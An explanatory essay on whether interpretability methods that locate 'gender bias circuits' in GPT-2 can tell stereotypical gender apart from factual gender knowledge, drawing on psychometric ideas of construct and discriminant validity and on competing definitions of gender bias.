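# Construct validity and discriminant validity in interpretability: when gender bias and gender knowledge share the same parts of a network

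## How researchers look for a behaviour inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they work together to produce its outputs. One practical hope is that researchers can find the parts that produce an unwanted behaviour and remove them without changing the rest of the network. Gender bias in language models (networks that predict the next word of a text) is a common test case.

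A language model continues the prompt "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she", and it will usually continue "The nurse is nice, isn't" the same way. The first "she" reflects knowledge of English, since a sister is female by definition, but the second reflects a stereotype, since the meaning of "nurse" doesn't specify a gender. Veloso and Schütze (2026), whose benchmark *GKnow* contains both prompts, call the gender of "sister" factual and the gender of "nurse" stereotypical.

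A good repair would stop the model from assuming that nurses are women but leave it able to talk about sisters. Whether removing parts of the network can do this depends on whether the same parts produce both completions, and Veloso and Schütze found heavy overlap.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive structure lets researchers assign credit to one component at a time.

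The components that do the adding are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each available position a weight and copying over a weighted mix of what is there. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and shrinks the result back to the original size. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is popular in this research because it is small, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for 144 heads in total.

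Given the prompt "The nurse is nice, isn't", the model predicts the next word at "isn't", which has no gender. Any information about gender has to come from "nurse", and only attention heads can move it to the end of the prompt. The same is true when the noun is "sister". Plausibly, early layers add information about female gender at the noun, a later head moves it to the end, and the last layers use it to predict "she". The architecture doesn't determine whether "nurse" and "sister" share all, part or none of this route.

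A component's activations are the values it takes on a given input. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to humans. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Superposition is still a hypothesis, but it has led many researchers to study directions instead of neurons. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto it gives a single number, which is supposed to measure how strongly some concept is present. A "female" direction should give a high number at "sister", and may well give one at "nurse" too.

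Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find such directions without naming the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the numbers in the list, and the second penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. These labels need checking, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

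### Reading activations and changing them

Probing is the easiest way to look inside a network. A researcher records the activations for many words and trains a simple classifier to predict some property from them, for instance whether the word is stereotypically female. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. However, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation can coincidentally contain information that the model never uses. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes.

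Ablation means switching a component off, by setting its activity to zero or to an average, to see what the model can no longer do. Zero can lie well outside the component's normal range, and then the model may break even if the component was unimportant. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) repeat this warning from earlier work. Veloso and Schütze still mostly use zero, because the debiasing studies they want to check did so.

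Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a network's activations without disabling any component. Adding the direction should increase some behaviour, and subtracting it should reduce that behaviour. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not mean the direction is all there is to how the model represents refusal, and the same caution would apply to a direction for gender bias.

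Activation patching replaces a component's activity with activity that the model really produces on a different input. In the gender case it goes like this:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, "The nurse said that", and note the probabilities of "she" and "he".
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, "The man said that", and save the output of one component.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the saved output in place of that component's own, and see how far the probabilities move.

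Researchers can run a network on two contrasting prompts, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output probabilities change. If they change a lot, the component carries some of the information that differs between the prompts. The method can only detect components involved in that difference, so the choice of prompts determines what a search can find.

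### The search for gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues did the early work here using causal mediation analysis, a method from the statistics of cause and effect. They illustrate it with a drug that gives patients a headache. The patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin has its own effect on their health, so the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, the input word corresponds to the drug, a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, and the pronoun to the patients' health.

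They measure bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They measured a component's indirect effect by activation patching, which meant keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving only that component the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the component at its "nurse" value.

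Vig and colleagues define a perfectly unbiased model as one with a ratio of 1. This makes sense for nurses, but if a model had a ratio of 1 after "The sister said that", its predictions would not reflect the meaning of "sister". Vig and colleagues were aware of the difference. Their list of professions had separate ratings for how far each word is female or male by definition and by stereotype, and they left words such as "actress" out of the total effect.

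Of the two experiments, the one about pronouns patched neurons at the profession word, using 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small the average total effect was about 112, against 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. When neurons were patched one at a time, their separate effects summed to only 4.0, against 112.3 for all the neurons together, so a search that scores neurons individually would miss nearly all of their combined effect.

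The experiment on attention heads used prompts that already contained a pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. Vig and colleagues swapped "she" for "he" and measured how the odds of the two continuations changed, rather than which pronoun the model predicted. Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the first six that their search picked were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network.

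Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for the heads behind pronoun predictions, also in GPT-2 small. They compared three search methods: the one from Vig and colleagues, an automated circuit search, and their own method, which learns which heads to swap. The methods agreed fairly well, with five heads appearing in the top ten of all three. But the heads were mostly in the final layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers, so the two studies identified different sets of heads as responsible for gender bias in the same model. Chintam and colleagues attribute this to the different datasets. Part of the reason may also be that the two teams patched different things, attention weights in 2020 and head outputs in 2023.

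### From components to circuits

A list of components leaves out how they are connected. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. To find one, researchers have to score the connections, usually called edges, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Patching them one at a time is slow, and impractical for large models.

Attribution is a faster way to estimate what patching would do. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's error on the task would change if an activation changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the corrupted and the clean activation gives the estimate. Edge attribution patching scores every edge this way from two forward runs of the model and one backward run. The estimate can fail when a neuron is already so active that a slight change makes no difference. The gradient is then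 zero, and so is the score, even if replacing the activation altogether would change the output.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. The score of an edge from component A to component B is the difference between A's output on the corrupted input and on the clean input, multiplied by the average slope of the error with respect to B's input. The slope is averaged over evenly spaced blends of the two inputs, from nearly all corrupted to fully clean, and five blends are enough in practice.

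Researchers test a candidate circuit by measuring its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour on a task that the circuit reproduces alone. They run the clean prompt through the circuit and feed every edge outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt. If b is the full model's score on the clean prompt, b′ its score on the corrupted prompt and m the circuit's score, then faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′). As an invented example, let the score be the number of points by which "she" is favoured over "he". If the full model scores 2 on the clean prompt, with "nurse", and −3 on the corrupted prompt, with "man", and the circuit scores 1, then the circuit's faithfulness is (1 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 0.8. Veloso and Schütze use 0.8 as their threshold, while Hanna and colleagues aim for 0.85 with 1 or 2% of the edges. On a gender bias task that contrasted "nurse" with "man" in this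 way, Hanna and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small with a faithfulness above 0.8.

A faithful circuit is enough, or nearly enough, to produce a behaviour, but it may also be enough to produce others. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from other tasks. A circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") was moderately faithful on the gender bias task, though nobody would call it a gender bias circuit. Hanna and colleagues suspect that it was moderately faithful because it is so large.

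### The inference from a lower score

If a search turns up a component X, and ablating X lowers the bias score, that result alone does not show that the bias is located in X. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a web catalogue that grades claims in interpretability, lists "Bias localized in removable components" among the claims whose evidence has not gone beyond a first identification.

The ablation shows that X contributes to the score on the test prompts. Concluding that bias is located in X requires two further assumptions. The first is that the score measures bias and not the use of gender in general. This is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a measurement as a measure of the thing it is named after. The second is that X's contribution to the score is the stereotype.

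Chintam and colleagues guess that their late heads carry gender information from the profession to the end of the sentence. This casts doubt on the second assumption, because such a head would be just as useful after "The sister said that". A search that contrasts "nurse" with "man" would rank the head highly whichever kind of gender it carries, because "man" is itself a word with factual gender. Switching the head off moves the ratio for "nurse" towards 1, which counts as less bias. The ratio for "sister" may also move towards 1, but a score computed only on professions like nursing would not reflect that loss.

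## Construct validity and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with test scores. A high score on an anxiety test may reflect anxiety, but ambition or a habit of ticking "yes" could also raise it, and nobody can observe anxiety directly to check. Two papers from the 1950s set out what evidence would help distinguish between these explanations, and some interpretability researchers now use their terms.

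### Where a construct gets its meaning

Researchers can check a test that predicts college grades by comparing its scores with the grades students later earn. They can't check an anxiety test this way, because no outside measure is good enough to define anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote about tests of this kind in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They call an attribute like anxiety a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers postulate and expect to show up in people's test performance.

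Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws, which they call a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Some of these laws link the construct to things people can observe (anxious students sweat when they hear that they have failed), and others link it to other constructs. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or no result could count against a claim about the construct. They accept that nobody will know precisely what anxiety is until all the laws about it are known.

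Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but someone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students hate to fail. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

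Low correlations matter as much as high ones, and they give a rough measure of how impure a test is. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance (the spread in scores) that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variance in the creativity test is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity to solve, then creativity accounts for at most 84% of the variance and, tentatively, at least 0.60², or 36%.

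A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the network may contain a false law, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers who blame the network can revise it, for example by splitting anxiety into types, but Cronbach and Meehl regard this as redefining the construct and ask for new data before anyone publishes the revised version. Researchers also have to agree on the network before they can agree on what the evidence shows. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, the same result may convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Bias benchmarks similarly use different definitions of gender bias.

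Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the advice to check their measures against a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Two traits and two methods

Two tests may agree because of how they ask, whatever they ask about. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treat every test as a combination of a trait, which is the attribute of interest, and a method, such as a questionnaire. With only one trait or only one method, nobody can tell how much each contributes to a correlation. Their solution is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented one:

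| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Stubbornness, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends' ratings | Stubbornness, friends' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | |
| Stubbornness, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, friends' ratings | 0.60 | 0.12 | (0.80) | |
| Stubbornness, friends' ratings | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.28 | (0.82) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how well a measure agrees with a repetition of itself. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for the other numbers:

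1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree well above zero. Here they correlate 0.60 for anxiety and 0.55 for stubbornness.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method (0.12 and 0.15).
3. One trait measured by two methods should correlate more strongly than two traits measured by one method. Here that means 0.60 and 0.55 against 0.30 and 0.28.
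4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are involved. This only becomes informative with three or more traits. If anxiety is closer to shyness than to stubbornness in the questionnaires, it should be closer to shyness in the ratings too.

Condition 1 is about convergent validity, the agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Conditions 2 to 4 are about discriminant validity, evidence that a measure of one construct is not also measuring a different one. Condition 3 is the most important for the gender case, and the typical matrix that Campbell and Fiske found in the literature failed it. Two of their real examples look like this next to the invented one:

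| Correlation between measures with | Anxiety and stubbornness (invented) | Mechanical and electrical knowledge | Courtesy and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.51 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.74, 0.27 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.14, 0.06 |

The courtesy and honesty data come from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their peers and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated strongly with peer ratings of honesty (0.74), but the two measures of courtesy barely correlated with each other (0.13). The likely reason is a halo effect, where raters give high marks on everything to people they like. Campbell and Fiske call such influences method variance. The word-association test was also very unreliable (0.28 for courtesy), which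 lowers every correlation with it.

Mechanical and electrical knowledge is a less obvious failure. Scores on verbal and pictorial questions correlated at 0.61 for mechanical knowledge and 0.51 for electrical knowledge, which would look respectable if a test manual printed only those figures. But verbal mechanical scores correlated slightly more strongly with verbal electrical scores (0.63) than with pictorial mechanical scores (0.61). Even measures that shared neither trait nor method correlated at 0.45 and 0.49. An analysis that Campbell and Fiske quote attributed 61% of the systematic variance to one general factor, and only a little over 11% to the difference between mechanical and electrical content. The general factor could be real competence, gained in an industrial workshop for example, or it could come from features that all four tests shared, such as a multiple-choice format. Campbell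 and Fiske think nobody can interpret it until someone adds methods and traits that differ more.

Sometimes a set of tests gives poor evidence for one trait but better evidence for others when the tests are regrouped. In the 1930s R. L. Thorndike compared subtests of "social intelligence" with subtests of "mental alertness". Three of the social intelligence subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and 0.29 to 0.48 with the mental alertness subtests, so the results did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske regrouped the correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, but memory did not.

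### Reliability without validity

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Giving someone the same questionnaire twice mainly tests reliability, while comparing their answers with friends' ratings comes closer to testing validity.

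In one of their examples, an experimenter measured hunger and thirst in rats by how much they ran in an activity wheel. Both measures were highly repeatable, with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92, but they correlated 0.87 with each other, about as highly as each did with itself. The wheel measure of hunger correlated only 0.48 with a measure of hunger from a different apparatus, an obstruction box, so the wheel was presumably measuring how much a rat tends to run in general.

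In interpretability, reliability means getting a similar result from fresh prompts of the same kind. Mechanistic Validity recommends an old formula for deciding how many prompts are enough. If the reliability is r, using n times as many prompts should raise it to nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), so a reliability of 0.6 with 50 prompts should rise to 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, with 100. But more prompts will not make the score valid. The catalogue reports a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues about a common score that measures how well a network's activations match a variable in a proposed explanation. Researchers compute it by fitting a translation from the activations to the variable. If the translation is flexible enough, the score is nearly perfect even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Repeating the measurement would give the same high score.

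### Does the attribute have to exist?

Cronbach and Meehl defined construct validity without requiring that constructs be real. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that validity theory went wrong here. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

Borsboom gives the argument at length in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Suppose psychologists say that intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. Too many things fit that description (parental income would presumably be one), and no theory in psychology is precise enough to single out one of them. So psychologists have to claim that "intelligence" refers to something real, and the claim may be false. A good match between predicted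 and observed correlations is then evidence for validity but does not constitute it. It also follows that validity does not come in degrees, because IQ scores either measure intelligence or they don't, even if it may be hard to find out which.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. If a history exam uses difficult prose, weak readers will get low marks that do not reflect their knowledge of history. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance. The marks might still be a fair way to choose people for a job that requires both history and reading. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant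 to measure. Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, and warns that the name of a construct carries value judgements that people then act on.

Borsboom replies that what Messick calls validity is actually validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. Their disagreement is partly about the word. Most people define construct validity as a degree of support from evidence and theory, which follows Messick's usage. But they also disagree about whether a measure can be valid when the thing it is supposed to measure doesn't exist. Borsboom thinks it can't, and says that Messick allowed it in an earlier work.

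### The claim that a circuit implements gender bias

By Borsboom's standard, someone who claims that a circuit implements gender bias first has to show that the network contains a distinct gender bias. Perhaps GPT-2 has a single store of associations between nouns and genders, and uses it for both "sister" and "nurse". Its outputs would still be biased, but the network would contain no separate bias for a circuit to implement. If there is a separate bias, they then have to show that it causes the search result. One way might be to train some copies of a model to be more biased and others less, keep their handling of words like "sister" the same, and see whether the search result changes with the bias.

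Borsboom's definition is also oddly lenient. If a score responds to both gender bias and gender knowledge, then both exist and both cause the score, so it seems to be valid for each. Borsboom treats how well a test measures its attribute as a separate, technical matter. That is a defensible use of "validity", but anyone who plans to delete the circuit needs to know if the score responds to both.

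For Messick, the evidence a claim needs depends on how the claim will be used. To describe how a model picks pronouns after "nurse", it may be enough to show that the circuit reproduces those predictions. To justify removing the circuit from a model that people use, researchers would also need evidence about what else the removal does. Factual gender would count as construct-irrelevant variance in the bias score, and a score computed only from pronouns after job titles would underrepresent gender bias. The label also matters, because people who hear of a "gender bias circuit" will want it removed but might hesitate if the same heads were called a "gender circuit".

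Cronbach and Meehl would write down what else should be true if the claim is right. For example, the circuit should matter in sentences unlike those used to find it, and matter little for "sister". Mechanistic Validity gives the induction head as a construct with a well-developed network of such expected relationships. An induction head is an attention head that looks back to the previous occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it. The construct is linked to that attention pattern, a helper head in an earlier layer, better predictions on repeated text, and a sudden change in the loss during training. Researchers can test each link separately. Gender bias circuits don't yet have a comparable network.

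### Carrying the matrix over to networks

Mechanistic Validity also translates Campbell and Fiske's matrix. The behaviour replaces the trait, the localisation technique replaces the method, and the set of components the technique finds replaces the score. Sets do not have correlations, so the catalogue compares them by Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one technique finds 26 heads and another finds 24, with 20 in common, the similarity is 20/30, or 0.67. The catalogue treats anything above 0.6 between independent techniques as strong agreement and anything below 0.3 as a warning.

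Suppose two techniques each return ten heads for stereotypical gender and ten for factual gender. If their lists for stereotypical gender share seven heads, the similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. If either technique's lists for the two behaviours share four heads, that similarity is 4/16, or 0.25, and condition 3 holds for stereotypical gender. If those lists share eight heads, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, and the condition fails.

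The failure would have two possible explanations. The technique may pick out the same heads whatever the behaviour, much as the children gave popular classmates good marks for everything, or the model may really use the same heads for gender bias and gender knowledge. The same puzzle arose with mechanical and electrical knowledge, and the remedy is similar. Researchers can add a technique that works on different principles and a behaviour unrelated to gender, such as subject-verb agreement. If the same heads turn up for that behaviour too, the overlap is not specific to gender. The heavy overlap that Veloso and Schütze found needs this check before anyone treats it as a fact about gender in the model.

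Techniques also have to be independent. Two techniques that both rely on gradients share an assumption, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. Even independent techniques can agree on the wrong thing. The three search methods that Chintam and colleagues compared shared five heads in their top tens, so any two of those lists have a Jaccard similarity of at least 5/15, or 0.33. This is some evidence of convergence, but without a matching search for factual gender, we can't tell whether the five heads are specific to stereotypes.

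They found late heads, while Vig and colleagues found mid-layer heads, which looks like a failure to converge. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for such a result: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The last is quite plausible for gender bias, because choosing a pronoun and working out whom a pronoun refers to are different tasks.

The analogy is loose, partly because a correlation of zero means no relation, whereas the Jaccard similarity expected by chance depends on the sizes of the sets. Two random sets of ten heads out of 144 would have a similarity of about 0.04, but two random sets that each contain half of the components would have a similarity of about 0.33. Any overlap between large circuits therefore has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance.

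Psychological correlations also describe differences between people. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a causal relation between an attribute and test scores across a population does not establish the same relation within any one person. A circuit claim is about the inside of one model, so it needs evidence that psychological tests were not designed to give. A model may also have several circuits for one behaviour. *Mechanistic Validity* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found different circuits that were equally faithful on the same task. Two techniques could therefore return different circuits without either being wrong.

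The biggest difference is that interpretability researchers can intervene on components, while psychologists can rarely intervene on traits. Cronbach and Meehl mention one drastic case in which patients who had had brain surgery did worse on the psychologist Porteus's maze test, but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. Porteus took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning. In a network, researchers can switch off a head, test both behaviours, and switch the head back on, so they don't have to infer from overlapping lists of components whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts.

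Intervention still doesn't settle what to call the thing that changed. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) imagine a flawless randomised trial in which a court sends some people an ordinary reminder about jury service and others a postcard that threatens fines or prison. Turnout is 10% higher with the threat. The researchers conclude that threats work, but the threatening postcard also had more text, which may have caused the difference. Ablating a head leaves a similar doubt about what the head carries.

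## What gender bias means, and which gender knowledge is legitimate

Researchers have to distinguish gender bias from gender knowledge before they can test whether the two are separate inside a model. The distinction looks easy for "sister" and "nurse", but it is harder for first names, the fact that most nurses are women, diseases that are more common in one sex, and the pronoun for a person whose gender is unstated. Researchers use at least three definitions of gender bias, based on word meaning, a reference distribution, or relevance to the task, and these often classify the hard cases differently.

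### Word meaning

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studies word embeddings, an older technology that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In a popular embedding built from Google News articles, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The same arithmetic on "computer programmer" gives "homemaker".

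Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the gender association of "homemaker" but keep that of "queen", so they divided the vocabulary into gender-specific and gender-neutral words. Gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", have a gender by definition, and all other words are gender-neutral. By their definition, a gender-neutral word is biased if it is closer to one word of a pair like "man" and "woman" than to the other.

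To measure this, they took the vector differences for ten such pairs and computed the direction g that the differences mostly share. The direct bias of an embedding is the average of |cos(w, g)|^c over all neutral words w. The cosine is 0 if a word's vector has no component along the gender direction, and 1 or −1 if it lies entirely along it. A larger c gives small components less weight. With c = 1, the direct bias over a list of 327 occupations was 0.08.

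The average covers only neutral words, so it depends on who decides which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words like "female" and "son", then picked out 218 gender-specific words by hand from a vocabulary of 26,377. They admit the choice is partly subjective. "Beard" and "estrogen" are hard to classify because some women have beards and men have small amounts of estrogen. "Rabbi" is no longer male by definition in congregations that recognise female rabbis. "Nursing" is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding.

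First names are hard to classify because they have no definition to consult. Bolukbasi and colleagues used Mary and John as one of their ten pairs, and tested each pair on two lists of 100 words from crowd workers, one gendered by definition and the other by stereotype. The direction from "he" to "she" sorted female from male words correctly for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. The direction from "John" to "Mary" was more accurate on the stereotyped words (87%) than on the definitional ones (75%). Neither direction separates the two kinds of word, because both kinds score highly on it.

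Diseases are also hard to classify. The embedding produced the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", which crowd workers rated as appropriate. But men can get breast cancer, so its association with women reflects frequency, as it does for "nurse". Under a strict reading of the word-meaning definition, a medical model that associated breast cancer with women would be biased. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that gender associations may carry useful statistics in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

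Their repair sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero and leaves gender-specific words unchanged. It cut the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 analogies from 19% to 6% and preserved the pairing of the two cancers. The repair could exempt "sister" because the researchers supplied a list of words to leave alone.

### Departure from a reference

Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that bias is always relative to a reference. A translation model that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training data is unbiased relative to that data but may be biased relative to an ideal of equality. They define social bias as the divergence between observed associations and a set of reference associations, which researchers have to choose and state.

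Bias is calculated by measuring how strongly the concept goes with each group, dividing each measurement by the total so that the results add up to 1, and summing their absolute differences from the reference. In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", or 88% and 12% of the two pronouns' total. Against an equal split, the bias is 0.38 + 0.38, or 0.76. If the reference were instead labour statistics that put women at 90% of nurses, the bias would be only 0.04, slightly in favour of "he".

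| Split between "she" and "he" after "nurse" | Bias against an equal split | Bias against 90% women |
|---|---|---|
| 88% and 12% (the example model) | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Vig and colleagues use the equal split. A repair that achieved it would remove all of the bias measured against that split, but would multiply the bias measured against the other reference by about twenty. The last row matters because a model that always writes its most likely word will call every nurse "she", even if its probabilities match the labour statistics.

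Bommasani and Liang see the free choice of reference as an advantage, since people with different values can use the same method. But users must then decide the hard cases themselves. "Sister" needs a reference of 100% women, and only the word's meaning justifies treating it differently from "nurse". For "Mary" the natural reference is the share of Marys who are women, and for breast cancer it is the share of patients who are women. For a particular nurse whose gender is unstated, labour statistics give only the probability that the nurse is a woman. A split between "he" and "she" also ignores "they", which may be the best choice.

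Bommasani and Liang report that their bias measure for word embeddings correlates strongly with trends in US employment, whereas some earlier measures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with them. They count this in its favour. The correlation is good convergent evidence, but it does not show discriminant validity between gender bias and gender knowledge, because a measure of how much an embedding reflects about who does which job would show the same correlation.

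### Relevance to the task

A third approach is to ask whether gender affects a decision by a route that it shouldn't. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, express this with causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, Berkeley admitted a lower share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department they did slightly better than men. Gender affected admission through the choice of department, and if we accept that route as fair, department is what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from gender to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

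They also define a more permissive criterion, which allows every path except those through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as a first name, that is correlated with gender and should not affect the decision. A decision R shows no proxy discrimination if it has the same distribution whatever value we set the proxy P to, written P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)). Here "do" means changing the proxy itself without changing its causes, for instance by sending out the same CV under the names Mary and John.

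Deleting a component that uses an applicant's name can therefore make a network's scores less fair. Suppose a CV score is R = aP + bX, where P is the name in numerical form and X is a rating from an earlier employer. If the name influenced the employer, X contains a term kP, and the name's total effect on the score is (a + bk)P. This is zero only if a = −bk, so the scorer has to use the name to cancel its influence on the rating. If a network worked like this, ablating the component that uses the name would leave the term bkP in the score.

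The relevance definition handles first names well. It allows a model to use "Mary" to choose "she", but not to rank a programmer lower. It also allows a model to use sex when estimating the risk of a disease. It is less helpful for "The nurse said that she", because gender affects who becomes a nurse, and the word "nurse" affects the model's pronoun. We will find no unresolved discrimination if we treat occupation as a resolving variable, like department at Berkeley, but we will find proxy discrimination if we treat it as a proxy, because changing "nurse" to "pilot" changes the pronoun. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy is just a variable downstream of gender that we choose to label as one.

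They also prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of gender, features, outcomes and predictions can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Two different causal graphs can produce the same distribution even though the predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them. Ablation doesn't reveal which graph is correct, because it shows how a model turns its input into a prediction, and the graphs differ in how gender shaped the input.

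The three definitions compare as follows:

| Case | Word meaning | Reference distribution | Relevance to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" followed by "she" | Unclear, as names have no definition | Bias against an equal split, not against the share of Marys who are women | Legitimate for a pronoun, bias in scoring a CV |
| Associating nurses with women | Bias | Bias against an equal split, not against labour statistics | Legitimate in describing the workforce, bias in hiring |
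| Associating breast cancer with women | Bias | Bias against an equal split, not against patient statistics | Legitimate in estimating risk |
| "She" for a nurse of unstated gender | Bias | Depends on the reference | Depends on whether occupation is a resolving variable or a proxy |

### When different treatment is correct

Most bias benchmarks reward equal treatment, which leaves these questions unanswered. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them assume a fair model makes no distinction between groups. But a model has to distinguish between men and women to describe the US compulsory draft correctly, because it applies only to men.

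Wang and colleagues sort benchmarks into three kinds. Descriptive benchmarks test facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative benchmarks test value judgements, such as who should get a loan. Correlation benchmarks measure associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the earlier benchmarks were of this third kind, and predicting a pronoun after "The nurse said that" fits it too.

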